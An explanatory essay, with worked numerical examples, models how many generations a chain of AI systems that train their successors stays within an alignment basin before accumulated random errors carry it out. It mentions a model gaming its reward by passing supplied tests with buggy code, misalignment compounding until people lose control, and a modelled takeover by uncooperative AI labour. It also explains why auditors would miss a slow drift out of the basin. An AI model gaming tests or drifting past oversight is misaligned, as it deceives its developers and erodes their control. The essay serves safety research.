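# How many generations an AI lineage stays aligned: noise-driven escape from an alignment basin

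## What it means for a line of AI systems to stay in an alignment basin

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose aims are the ones people intend them to have. Researchers mostly study one system at a time, but AI systems now do much of the work of building other AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase. If that trend runs far enough, an AI system could design and train its own successor, and a fault in one system could then pass to the next and on to later ones.

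A *generation* here is one step in which an AI system, with or without people, produces its successor. A *lineage* is a chain of AI systems in which each produced the next. The question is how many generations a lineage that starts well aligned will stay aligned.

### The argument for a basin

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the hopeful answer in *Corrigibility* (2017). He uses "corrigible" in a broad sense, for a system that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control, and that helps make sure their other AI systems do the same. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, uses a narrower sense, in which a corrigible agent does not resist when authorised people change its goals or constraints. Christiano's argument depends on the broad sense, because a system that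 merely tolerates correction does nothing to improve its successor.

Suppose a system has learned a slightly distorted version of what its overseer wants. An ordinary goal-directed system prefers successors that share its own preferences, so it passes the distortion on, and careless copying may make it worse. A corrigible system prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. It can help correct the distortion without knowing where its picture of those preferences is wrong, as long as it knows that the overseer would like the picture to become more accurate, which is far easier to know. A neighbourhood of imperfect starting points therefore leads towards the same place. Mathematicians call such a neighbourhood a basin of attraction, by analogy with the land that drains into a river.

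Christiano contrasts successive AI systems walking along a balance beam, where they could fall off at any moment, with systems walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes lead back to the path. The ravine picture requires that the systems not "jump to a completely different part of the landscape". He also grants that some small changes to a mind would tip it off the beam, and that developers would have to keep such changes out of the likely successors. He concludes from the ravine picture that one can treat failures as discrete events and worry less about slight perturbations. This conclusion is questionable because slight perturbations can add up.

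Later work has both developed and disputed the idea. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) adds that each system only has to align a slightly more capable one, not a vastly smarter one. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI systems are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. Its author is fairly confident that something like this exists but unsure how it works or how hard it is to reach. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) rejects the idea. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* favors it, but lists among its requirements that the path must not leave the basin before it converges.

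In Anthropic's June 2026 piece, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark raise the opposite worry, that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as the models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. They also allow that well-aligned models might find solutions that people have missed. "Compound" could describe two different processes. An inherited error might grow by itself from one generation to the next. Or inherited errors might shrink, as Christiano expects, while every generation adds new ones that occasionally accumulate. In the second case the lineage has an alignment basin, but it can still leave the basin when enough errors accumulate.

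### One equation for the pull and the errors

A single line holds both the pull towards alignment and the fresh errors:

x(n+1) = f(x(n)) + σξ(n+1)

The variable n counts generations, and x(n) is the *alignment error* of generation n, which measures how far that system's aims are from the intended ones. Zero is perfect alignment, and positive and negative values are errors in opposite directions. Using one number is a drastic simplification. In the discussion under *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), a reply to Christiano, one commenter guesses that the basin is very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. The reply itself raises another problem, that the overseer's preferences may be a distorted version of their true values, in which case a lineage could settle exactly on the wrong point. The equation doesn't account for this because it takes the intended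 aims as given.

The *succession map* f gives the successor's expected error as a function of its predecessor's error, x. *Spontaneous and Collective Learning in a Minimal Agent-Environment Model* (2025) derives a rule of this kind for simple learners that repeatedly retrain on labels they produced themselves. The simplest choice is f(x) = ax, where a is the *contraction factor*, the share of an inherited error that passes to the next generation. With a = 0.8, each generation removes a fifth of the error it inherits. With a = 1, it removes none, and the error follows a random walk. With a above 1, each generation amplifies the error it inherits.

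The remaining term is the fresh error. Each generation has a new random draw, ξ(n+1), with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The *noise scale* σ converts this draw into units of alignment error, so σ is the standard deviation of the random error that one generation adds.

The following example uses a = 0.8, σ = 0.5, a starting error of 1 and three invented draws. These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for any real AI system.

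| Generation | Inherited error | Part passed on (× 0.8) | Random draw ξ | Error added (× 0.5) | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | +1.2 | +0.60 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.12 | −0.4 | −0.20 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.74 | +2.0 | +1.00 | 1.74 |

Without noise, the error would have fallen from 1 to 0.80, then 0.64, then 0.51. With noise, the third generation's error is more than three times as large, even though the correction worked as specified at every step.

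Suppose that an error above 3 counts as failure and that a lineage starts at zero. It could reach that level through one draw of 6 or through five draws of 2 in a row, which would raise the error to 1.00, 1.80, 2.44, 2.95 and then 3.36. If the draws follow a Gaussian distribution, the chance of a single draw of 6 or more is about one in a billion, and the chance of five successive draws of 2 or more is about six in a billion. The run of moderate errors is therefore the more likely way to fail, though no single generation in it would look disastrous.

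### Where the random error comes from

Training involves chance at many points. A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices, can fix a model's initial parameters and the order in which it sees its data. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports on models trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Near sharp transitions in behaviour, identical training settings gave a positive score on a logic probe in one run and a negative score in another. This shows that seeds can matter, but the probe measured reasoning rather than aims, so the result doesn't tell us how large σ is for alignment. The choice of data adds further variation, because any training set is a sample and a different sample would have produced a slightly different model.

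Graders are another source of error. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked to speed up some code and writes a version that passes every test supplied but has a subtle bug on an untested input. The model's reward goes up even though it hasn't done the intended task. The AI that does the training can also make mistakes. In an example from *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), an inaccurate summary becomes the basis for reusable skills, and the apparent success of those skills reinforces the original error. Such mistakes may not be rare. Anthropic put Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks at 76% in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude, so about a quarter of those sessions fell short of clear success.

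Some of this is bias, not noise in the equation's sense. A grader with the same blind spot in every generation pushes the lineage in the same direction each time, so its effect belongs in f and moves the lineage's resting point away from zero. Only the part that varies from one generation to the next belongs in σ. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) similarly splits the errors of frontier reasoning models into bias and variance, but within single models rather than along a lineage.

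### A danger threshold and the edge of the basin

If f(x) = 0.8x holds for every x, the basin has no edge. An error of 3 shrinks to 2.4, an error of 300 shrinks to 240, and the lineage is always pulled back toward zero error. The line at 3 in the example above was therefore only a *danger threshold*, a level that somebody picks because a system that far off could do serious harm. A lineage that crosses it is still corrected at the same rate and will probably come back, though the harm it does in the meantime may be permanent.

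A basin has a true edge only if the pull back weakens with distance and finally reverses. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect this, since a system that is far enough off is no longer corrigible and so no longer tries to bring its successors closer to the overseer's wishes. The map f(x) = 0.8x + 0.2x³/9 has such an edge at 3. Close to zero the cubic term hardly matters, and errors shrink by about a fifth per generation as before. Without noise, a lineage that starts at exactly 3 stays there. One that starts at 2.9 goes to 2.86, 2.81 and 2.74, moving slowly at first and then faster towards zero, while one that starts at 3.1 goes to 3.14, 3.20 and 3.29 and keeps going.

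The *alignment basin* is the set of starting errors from which a noise-free lineage returns towards alignment, here everything between −3 and 3. The *basin width* R, the distance from its centre to its edge, is 3. The *first-passage time* is the number of generations until a lineage first leaves the basin, and its average is the lineage's *expected lifetime*, T. A first-passage time for a danger threshold instead measures how long until the lineage is dangerous, whether or not it would have recovered. A lucky draw can return a lineage that has just crossed the basin's edge, but a large enough draw becomes rare further out.

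An AI lineage can cross a danger threshold without its misalignment continuing to grow. *dynamical models of ai governability*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, models cooperative and uncooperative AI labour competing to build the next generation of AI. Cooperative labour produces some uncooperative labour by accident, which the paper calls leakage. The paper sets a high-risk line at a 10% uncooperative share, a figure it describes as chosen "somewhat arbitrarily". On its central estimates, the share crosses that line and then levels off at about 25%, but somewhat more pessimistic inputs lead to a full takeover. EleutherAI makes little of the difference between levelling off and takeover, since it built the model for a world in which cooperative systems are a large majority. The equations also contain no random term, so a given set of inputs always produces the same result.

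### Established mathematics, new application

In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out how fast random noise carries a particle over an energy barrier, and around 1970 Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell built a general theory of systems under small random disturbances. Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, tells this history and credits a 1990 work by Kifer for the discrete-time version, which suits generations. Any path out of a basin has to move against the basin's pull, the noise has to supply every push, and the probabilities of independent pushes multiply, so the expected wait grows exponentially as the noise gets weaker.

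Yan also gives a warning that applies to judging a lineage by how quickly it corrects small errors. In a simulated ecosystem with two stable states, one state recovered from small disturbances about twice as fast as the other, yet the system spent over 64% of its time in the slower one. We can therefore infer little about how far away the edge is from a reassuring value of a near the centre.

Researchers have applied escape theory to several problems in machine learning. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies it to text generators that fall into repetition loops and eventually get out, and collects work on training runs that move from one solution to another. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) is motivated by AI safety but calculates how long such moves take within one training process. *A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality*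 (2025) is the closest in form to the lineage problem. It combines drift, noise and first-passage times to harmful thresholds, but within a single model's chain of reasoning.

No published work appears to apply escape times to a lineage of AI systems. In the closest work, *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (2025), Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine the hypothesis that an aligned system will generally drift into misalignment after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable tests. They think this is probably false for current AI agents. In one simulation they gave each of 10,000 agents its own chance of drifting, removed the misaligned agents that a detector could catch, and replaced them with aligned ones. Alignment fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because selection removed the agents that drifted quickly.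 A different starting mix of agents gave much faster decay. The simulation has no basin to escape from, because its agents are either aligned or not, with no distance from alignment and no pull back towards it.

Other formal work on AI descent studies competition between types. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) tracks fitness through a family tree of programs. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), alignment that people installed while they had control can erode afterwards if it burdens the systems that carry it and doesn't help them reproduce.

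The application to AI lineages is new, and its inputs are largely unmeasured. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that alignment-related outcomes can shift over a limited sequence of updates and treats longer sequences as an open question. The lack of measurements matters because the noise scale, σ, appears inside an exponential in the formula for expected lifetime. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) applies Kramers' theory to a different problem, how long a policy for human oversight of AI takes to return to its earlier, more permissive state after a shock. In its worked example, the expected wait is 10^34.7 periods when the noise scale is 0.05 and 10^2.5 periods when it is 0.20, so an estimate of σ that is wrong by a factor of four would put the expected wait wrong by 32 orders of magnitude.

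## Expected lifetime when each generation shrinks inherited error and adds Gaussian noise

The expected lifetime is easiest to derive when the succession map is a straight line, f(x) = ax with a between 0 and 1, and the random draws are Gaussian. The lineage starts at zero error, and its life ends in the first generation whose error reaches R in either direction. With a straight-line map, R is strictly a danger threshold, not the edge of a basin. The calculation also covers maps that are straight only as far as R because, as Högnäs and Jung (2025) point out in *Exit times for some nonlinear autoregressive processes*, the shape of f outside the interval from −R to R has no effect on the first exit from it.

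Statisticians call this an autoregressive process because each value depends on the one before. They have studied its exit times in work on extinction and factory quality control, and the formula and some of the numbers from that work also apply to lineages.

### How far errors spread in the long run

Correction never brings a noisy lineage to rest at zero. Each generation multiplies the inherited error by a, which multiplies its variance (the square of the standard deviation) by a². It then adds fresh noise with variance σ². The variances of independent quantities add, so

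new variance = a² × old variance + σ²

The variance settles at the value v that this rule leaves unchanged. Solving v = a²v + σ² gives v = σ²/(1 − a²), and the long-run standard deviation of the error is

s = σ/√(1 − a²)

With a = 0.8, √(1 − a²) is 0.6, so the long-run spread is 1.67 times the noise of a single generation. If a lineage starts at zero error and σ is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.100 after one generation, 0.143 after three and 0.157 after five, which is already close to the limit of 0.167. Weaker correction widens the long-run spread to 3.2σ at a = 0.95 and 7.1σ at a = 0.99, and the spread grows without limit as a approaches 1.

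Ordinary fluctuations will soon carry the lineage out of the basin if R is only one or two long-run standard deviations from zero. If R is many standard deviations away, the lineage leaves only after an unusual run of errors, so its expected lifetime depends on how rare such runs are.

### The large deviation principle

Large deviation theory is the branch of probability that measures how quickly the chances of very unusual outcomes fall towards zero. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (Touchette, 2009) introduces it with a string of random bits, which are equivalent to coin tosses. The chance that a fraction r of n fair tosses come up heads is roughly exp(−nI(r)), where I(r) is zero at one half and rises on either side. For 75% heads, I is 0.131, so the estimate for 100 tosses is about two in a million. The exact chance is about two in ten million, because the estimate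 leaves out a factor that changes slowly with n. Going from 100 tosses to 200 divides the exponential by about another 480,000, while the factor by which the estimate is too high grows only from about 11 to 15. The exponential therefore almost entirely determines how small the chance of a rare event is.

The same reasoning applies to a whole path of errors through a lineage. Write w for the error that one generation adds, its *kick*. The probability density of a Gaussian kick is proportional to exp(−w²/2σ²). The kicks are independent, so their densities multiply, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The density of a path is therefore proportional to

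exp(−(total squared noise)/2σ²)

Under the large deviation principle for a lineage, a path's probability falls exponentially with its total squared noise. The *cost* of a path is half that total. Klebaner and Liptser (1996), in *Large Deviations for Past-Dependent Recursions*, proved the principle for a broad class of step-by-step processes, including some with non-Gaussian noise, where the cost has a different formula.

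A lineage can leave the interval by countless routes, but when the noise is weak, those with the least total squared noise account for most exits. Suppose one route has a total squared noise of 0.09 and another has 0.25. With σ = 0.1, the exponential for the first route is about 3,000 times that for the second. With σ = 0.05, the ratio is about 80 trillion. To find how often a lineage leaves, we therefore only need the route with the least total squared noise.

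### The cheapest exit path

Suppose that the lineage starts at zero and reaches R in generation N. A kick in that last generation counts in full. A kick one generation earlier has shrunk by a factor of a by the time of the exit, a kick two generations earlier by a², and so on. The final error is the sum of what remains:

R = w(N) + a·w(N−1) + a²·w(N−2) + …

The task is to satisfy this equation with the smallest possible sum of squares. Putting everything into the last kick wastes nothing to correction, but squaring penalises large kicks heavily, and two kicks of half the size have only half the total squared noise. The best compromise makes each kick proportional to the share of it that survives until the exit. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, proves that no other choice does better. The minimum total squared noise for an exit in N generations is

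R²(1 − a²)/(1 − a^(2N))

As the path length N grows, the denominator approaches 1 and the total falls toward R²(1 − a²), which is the barrier. The minimum action for an exit path is half the barrier, R²(1 − a²)/2.

Along that path the errors are …, a³R, a²R, aR, R. Without noise, a lineage that started at R would recover through R, aR, a²R, …, so the most likely way out is the recovery path in reverse. We can check the barrier by summing the squares of the kicks along this path. One generation before the exit the error is aR, which correction would reduce to a²R, so the last kick has to be R − a²R, or R(1 − a²). The kick before it is a times as large, and the one before that a² times. The sum of their squares is again R²(1 − a²).

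### How the expected lifetime grows

If an escape has a probability of roughly exp(−cost/σ²) in any stretch of generations, the average wait for one is roughly the reciprocal. The expected lifetime therefore grows like

T ~ exp[R²(1 − a²)/(2σ²)]

Since s² = σ²/(1 − a²), the exponent also equals R²/(2s²), which is half the square of R/s, the number of long-run standard deviations between zero and the edge. The exact theorem is that σ² ln T tends to R²(1 − a²)/2 as σ tends to zero.

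One half of the proof, by Klebaner and Liptser, shows that T grows no faster than the formula. They divide the lineage's life into blocks of M generations. A lineage is least likely to exit during a block if it starts that block at zero. If p is the chance of exit in that case, then every block has at least a chance p of an exit, so the expected number of blocks is at most 1/p and T is at most M/p. The large deviation principle gives p, and because M is fixed, it stops mattering as σ shrinks.

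Ruths used a method of Novikov's to prove in 2008 that T grows at least this fast, according to Koski, Jung and Högnäs in *Exit Times for ARMA Processes*. Jung (2012) reaches the same bound by a more elementary method in *Exit times for multivariate autoregressive processes*. The error in any one generation is Gaussian with a standard deviation of at most s, so the chance that it lies beyond R is at most 2exp(−R²/2s²). The chance of an exit in the first N generations is at most N times that, so an exit is unlikely until N is comparable to exp(R²/2s²).

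Jung's theorem also covers several kinds of error. When the exit depends on a weighted sum of the errors, the exponent depends only on the long-run variance of that sum. In Jung's example, each generation keeps 0.8 of a first error and 0.5 of a second, and also adds the whole inherited second error to the first. The lineage exits when the sum of the two errors reaches 1 or −1. The long-run variance of the sum is about 15σ², compared with 4.1σ² if the errors did not mix, so mixing cuts the exponent by a factor of 3.6. A developer who measured only how well each error shrinks on its own would badly overestimate the lifetime.

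### A worked example

With a = 0.8, σ = 0.1 and R = 0.5, the exponent is 0.25 × 0.36/0.02 = 4.5, and e^4.5 is about 90. These values are again illustrative, not estimates for any real AI system. The expected lifetime is not 90 generations, because it also depends on the factor that multiplies the exponential.

This is too low, given the long-run spread. With s = 0.167, the edge lies three standard deviations from zero, and a Gaussian quantity is that far out only 0.27% of the time, or once in 370. Quality engineers use the same threshold on the standard control chart, which plots measurements from a production line and raises an alarm when one falls more than three standard deviations from its target. *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) lists an average of 370.4 measurements before a false alarm when the line is working normally.

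Unlike successive measurements on that chart, successive errors in a lineage are dependent, which lengthens the wait. A lineage beyond the line is more likely than usual to be beyond it in the next generation too, so its time outside comes in clusters with longer gaps between them. Högnäs and Jung connect exit times to a 1947 theorem by Mark Kac, which gives a lower bound on the wait. By this theorem, the average time between visits to a region is the reciprocal of the long-run share of time spent there. For the region beyond the line, that average is 370 generations. Many of these return times are short because they begin outside the line. Zero is the safest starting point, so a lineage that begins there lasts at least 370 generations on average.

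A different control chart gives a closer answer. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, studied charts that track a running average, in which each new value is λ times the latest measurement plus 1 − λ times the old average. This is the lineage equation with a = 1 − λ. For a healthy process with a = 0.8 and limits at 2.962 long-run standard deviations, they calculated that the running average first strays past its limits by chance after a mean of 500 steps. The edge in the worked example is slightly further out, so the expected lifetime is somewhat over 500 generations, about six times e^4.5.

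The theorem fixes the exponent but not the multiplying factor, so the gap doesn't contradict it. A factor of 6, or of 600, disappears from the limit because its logarithm times σ² goes to zero. Lucas and Saccucci's figures show how the multiplying factor varies. Every row below describes a process with an expected lifetime of 500 steps. The contraction factors and the distances in long-run standard deviations come from their paper, and the other columns follow by arithmetic.

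| Contraction factor a | Distance to edge, in long-run standard deviations | Distance to edge, in units of σ | Exponential alone | Multiplying factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.090 | 3.1 | 118 | 4.2 |
| 0.50 | 3.071 | 3.5 | 112 | 4.5 |
| 0.80 | 2.962 | 4.9 | 80 | 6.2 |
| 0.90 | 2.814 | 6.5 | 52 | 9.5 |
| 0.95 | 2.615 | 8.4 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.97 | 2.437 | 10.0 | 19 | 26 |

The multiplying factor rises with a because an error that is corrected slowly also changes slowly, which gives the lineage fewer separate chances to cross the edge. This only partly offsets the wider spread of errors that a larger a produces. To last 500 generations on average, a lineage that removes a fifth of its inherited error each generation needs an edge about five noise scales away, while one that removes 3% needs an edge ten noise scales away. The starting point hardly matters. With a = 0.8, drawing the initial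 error from its long-run distribution instead of starting at zero lowers the mean lifetime from 500 to 496 generations.

In simulations of the two-error example in Jung, the exponential accounts for most of the increase in mean exit time as the noise weakens. The mean rose from about 84 steps with σ = 0.12 to about six million with σ = 0.05, a factor of about 70,000. The exponential alone gives 10 and about 630,000. Across all six noise levels, the simulated mean was roughly 8 to 10 times the exponential. Jung ran only 100 simulations at each level, so each mean has a chance error of around 10%, which could account for much of the variation in that ratio.

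### Which quantity matters most

Halving σ in the worked example quadruples the exponent to 18. The next table varies only the noise, with a = 0.8 and R = 0.5 throughout. Its last column gives a lower bound on the expected lifetime, calculated as the reciprocal of the long-run share of time spent beyond the edge.

| Noise scale σ | Distance to edge, in long-run standard deviations | Exponent | Exponential alone | Expected lifetime is at least |
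|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 18 | 66 million | 507 million |
| 0.075 | 4 | 8 | 2,981 | 15,800 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 4.5 | 90 | 370 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 3 | 7 |

Halving the noise thus lengthens the lineage's expected lifetime roughly a millionfold. Doubling the basin width would have the same effect, since the formula depends on R and σ only through their ratio.

Improving correction helps less than reducing noise, because 1 − a² can never exceed 1. Lowering a from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the exponent from 4.5 to 8. Even if every generation erased all its inherited error, the exponent would only reach 12.5. Such a lineage would last until a single noise draw exceeded 5σ in either direction, which takes about 1.7 million generations on average. The original lineage would last far longer than that with half the noise. If these assumptions held for real systems, a developer who already had moderately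 good correction would gain more from making each generation's training more reliable than from making each system better at correcting its predecessor's faults.

### How such a lineage fails

In the worked example, the error on the most likely path to failure rises through 0.20, 0.26, 0.32 and 0.40 to 0.50. The last three noise terms are about 1.2σ, 1.4σ and 1.8σ, all in the same direction, and they make up 74% of the total squared noise. Noise at least that large in a particular direction occurs about once in 8, 13 and 28 generations respectively, so failure is again most likely to come from a run of moderately bad generations rather than a single extremely bad one.

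An exit in one generation takes a kick of 5σ, which has an exponent of 12.5. The exponent falls to 7.6 if the exit is spread over two generations, 6.1 over three, 5.0 over five and 4.6 over ten. Most of the reduction comes from the first few generations, so a typical failure develops over perhaps three to six generations. Any movement before that is hard to distinguish from the usual fluctuations.

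Real exits scatter around the most likely path. Among lineages whose error is 0.5 in some generation, the error one generation earlier averages 0.4, as on the most likely path, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The last kick averages 1.8σ, with a standard deviation of 0.8σ. A few lineages will leave after one very large kick, and others after a long series of small ones. The scatter gets smaller relative to the distance travelled as σ shrinks.

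This makes an exit hard to detect in advance. Three generations before the exit, the error on the most likely path is 0.256, about one and a half long-run standard deviations. An aligned lineage has an error at least that far from zero about an eighth of the time, and the error nearly always shrinks again. An auditor who looks only for unusually large new errors would find none on this path. An auditor who tracks the total error would see it rising, but would also see many similar rises that don't lead to an exit.

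The slow climb depends on correction that removes a fixed *share* of the error. Högnäs and Jung also analyse maps that remove a fixed *amount*, which wipes out small errors and reduces larger ones by the same quantity. If that amount is at least half the distance to the edge, then by their formula the most likely exit is a single large kick rather than a run of moderate errors, because each generation erases most of what the previous one added. Where a real lineage falls between these patterns depends on how its systems find and fix faults, and can't be determined from an average value of a.

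### When the estimate breaks down

The theorem applies to weak noise, and we can judge from the exponent whether the noise is weak enough. When the exponent is 18, the exponential is much larger than any plausible multiplying factor. At 4.5, the exponential gives the right order of magnitude at best. Near 1 or below, it is useless because the multiplying factor is larger than the exponential.

The last row of the noise table is already in this range. With σ = 0.2, the edge of the basin is 1.5 long-run standard deviations from the center, and the lineage would spend 13% of its time beyond it. The spread takes about five generations to get close to its long-run width, and the lower bound on the expected lifetime is only slightly longer, at seven generations. Ordinary noise carries the lineage out soon after errors have had time to build up, rather than a rare run of errors doing so after a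 long settled period.

The exponential estimate can also fail when correction is weak, even if each generation adds little noise. If σ stays at 0.1 and R at 0.5 but a = 1, nothing corrects inherited errors. The exponent is then zero, so the exponential gives a lifetime of one generation. The true expected lifetime is at least (R/σ)² = 25 generations, because each generation adds σ² to the expected squared error, and the squared error is at least R² at the exit. The same lower bound holds for any a below 1, because correction can only slow the growth of the squared error. With a = 0.97, the exponential gives only 2 generations.

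In all these cases the exponential underestimates the expected lifetime, but a wrong value of a can make it far too high. Högnäs and Jung prove that, for increasing maps that shrink every error inside the interval, stronger correction never lowers the barrier. The linear formula therefore does not overstate the exponent if correction removes at least a share 1 − a of the error everywhere out to R. But correction fades to zero at the true edge of a basin, so a formula that uses the value of a measured at the centre overstates the barrier.

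## Barrier height at the basin's edge and Kramers' formula

A fixed point of the map is an error x that a noise-free lineage passes on unchanged, so that f(x) = x. The straight line f(x) = ax has only one fixed point, at zero, so its basin has no edge. A basin that ends at R needs a second fixed point there, which means the map has to bend upwards until it meets the line y = x again.

The *pull*, x − f(x), is the amount of error that one generation removes. It falls to zero at the edge, where the slope of f is greater than 1. Any small distance from the edge therefore grows, as it did for the lineages that started at 2.9 and 3.1 under the map 0.8x + 0.2x³/9. This makes the edge an unstable fixed point.

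Noise can push a lineage out past this point, so the lineage stays near the stable fixed point at zero only for a time. *Noise-induced escape from bifurcating attractors* (2009), a study of noisy maps, calls such a state "metastable". How long the state lasts depends mainly on how much noise it takes to push the lineage to the edge.

### The quasi-potential

The *quasi-potential* V(x) is half the smallest total squared noise that can move the error from zero to x, along a path of any length. The name comes from physics, where the potential energy of a ball on a hillside is the work needed to lift it there. The expected lifetime grows like exp[V(R)/σ²], and the barrier is 2V(R).

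For the straight-line map, V(x) is x²(1 − a²)/2. This formula depends on each kick shrinking by the same factor a in every later generation. If the map is curved, the share of a kick that survives depends on where the lineage is, so we have to search over paths to find V(x).

Högnäs and Jung did part of this search with maps of the form f(x) = ax². With a = 1, the map corrects errors very well near the centre, where an error of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001. The correction is much weaker closer to the edge at 1, where an error of 0.9 becomes 0.81, then 0.66, then 0.43.

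A lineage that leaves in one generation needs a kick of 1, and half the square of that kick is 0.5. Over two generations, the path with the smallest half-sum of squared kicks starts with a kick to 0.707, which correction reduces to 0.5, followed by a kick of 0.5. Its half-sum is (0.5 + 0.25)/2, or 0.375. This is the bound Högnäs and Jung published for a = 1. They note that it may not be the best one, since they worked out only the two-generation path.

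A third generation lowers the total squared noise needed to reach the edge. Let v be the error after the second kick. The two-generation path to v with the least total squared noise passes through an error of √(v − ½), and its total is v − ¼. The third kick has to cover the distance from v² to 1, which adds (1 − v²)². The sum is smallest at v = 0.838, where v − v³ = ¼. The lineage then passes through errors of 0.581 and 0.838 on its way to 1, with kicks of 0.581, 0.500 and 0.298. Half the total squared noise is 0.338.

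| Generations on the path | Least cost of reaching the edge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.338 |
| 4 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.320 |
| No limit | 0.318 |

Longer paths lower V because the last stretch adds little to it. At 0.838 the pull is only 0.136, so a lineage that has got that far can wait there and move up in small steps. Because V appears in an exponent, lowering it from 0.375 to 0.318 divides the exponential by about 300 when σ = 0.1.

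The straight-line formula fails badly in the same example. The slope of x² at zero is zero, so somebody who measured correction only near the centre would conclude that each generation removes all inherited error. With a = 0, the straight-line formula gives 0.5, which at σ = 0.1 overstates the exponential by a factor of about 80 million.

This basin also has an edge at −1, because the map sends −1 to 1. The barrier there is the full 0.5, since f(x) is never negative and the last kick must cover a distance of at least 1. The barrier at +1 is lower, so with weak noise almost every lineage leaves there, although both edges are equally far from the centre.

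### Why a fading pull lowers the barrier

Högnäs and Jung's lemma implies that weaker correction never lengthens the bound on the lifetime, provided the map is increasing and shrinks every error inside the interval. The proof uses the fact that the escape path needing the least noise on such a map never steps backwards. Each kick along this path equals the next error minus what correction leaves of the previous one. Weaker correction leaves more, so the same path needs smaller kicks, and the weaker map's least-noise path needs no more noise than that.

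Högnäs and Jung's example from ecology gives an idea of the size of the effect. The Ricker model describes a population that grows when it is small and shrinks when it is crowded, and extinction is its unstable fixed point. With a growth rate of 0.6, the population rests at 0.6. For the barrier to moving 0.4 away from that level, a straight-line approximation gave 0.067, about a fifth higher than the 0.055 found by a numerical search on the real map. The approximation was this far off even though the path stopped two-thirds of the way to extinction, where there was still some pull back toward the resting level.

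### Kramers' formula

Searching over paths gives the exponent but not the multiplying factor. *Kramers' law* (2011), a review of the mathematics, also notes this limitation of large deviation theory. Kramers' calculation gives both the exponent and the factor for a particle that moves continuously. The version that suits a lineage has strong friction, so the particle carries no momentum from one moment to the next.

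Demaeyer and Gaspard (2013), in *Trace formula for activated escape in noisy maps*, write this formula in terms of a map. In the notation used here, the chance per generation of escaping over one edge is about

(1/2π) × √[(1 − f′(0)) × (f′(R) − 1)] × exp(−2U/σ²)

Here f′ is the slope of the map. U is the area between the line y = x and the curve y = f(x) from the centre to the edge, so it adds up the pull over that distance. The expected lifetime is 1 divided by the sum of these chances over all the edges.

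The exponential factor depends on the depth of the basin relative to the noise. For a map that changes errors only slightly in each generation, the quasi-potential at the basin's edge is very nearly 2U.

The term 1 − f′(0) is the share of a small error that one generation removes. Among basins of the same depth, stronger correction at the centre raises the chance of escape. It increases the density of lineages at the centre, and the density near the edge rises with it because the two are in a fixed ratio. In practice stronger correction also increases U, which lowers the chance of escape by far more.

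The term f′(R) − 1 measures how quickly a lineage moves away from the edge after crossing it. If the slope there is barely above 1, a lineage that has just crossed stays near the edge for a while, and noise often carries it back. The factor 1/2π comes from the Gaussian curves that describe the errors near the two fixed points.

Kramers' formula requires small changes in each generation. Both slopes should be close to 1, and a typical kick should be much smaller than the basin. A lineage that makes each model by lightly adjusting the last might satisfy this condition, but one whose training rebuilds its aims almost from scratch each time would not.

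### A worked example with a fading pull

The map f(x) = ax + (1 − a)x³ with a = 0.9 has a stable fixed point at zero and basin edges at 1 and −1. Each generation removes 10% of a very small error, 7.5% of an error of 0.5 and 1.9% of an error of 0.9. As before, these numbers only illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for real AI systems.

The pull is 0.1(x − x³), so the barrier height is U = 0.1 × (½ − ¼) = 0.025. With σ = 0.1, the exponent 2U/σ² is 5. The slopes are 0.9 at the centre and 1.2 at the edge, which differ from 1 by 0.1 and 0.2, and the square root of 0.1 × 0.2 is 0.141. Dividing by 2π gives 0.0225, and multiplying by e^−5 gives a chance of about 0.00015 per generation of escape over each edge. With two edges, the expected lifetime is about 3,300 generations.

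| Noise scale σ | Exponent with fading pull | Exponent from the straight-line formula | Expected lifetime by Kramers' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 38 | 11 billion |
| 0.075 | 8.9 | 16.9 | 161,000 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9.5 | 3,300 |
| 0.15 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 200 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because Kramers' formula, like the exponential estimate, assumes weak noise.

A fading pull roughly halves the depth. For any map of this cubic form, the exponent is about 1/(1 + a) times the straight-line value, or 53% of it when a = 0.9. The lifetime falls by much more than half. If the 10% correction held all the way to 1, the edge would be 4.4 long-run standard deviations from the centre and the lineage would last at least 76,000 generations on average. With the fading pull, it lasts less than a twentieth as long. A test of how well the lineage corrects small errors would give the same result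 in both cases.

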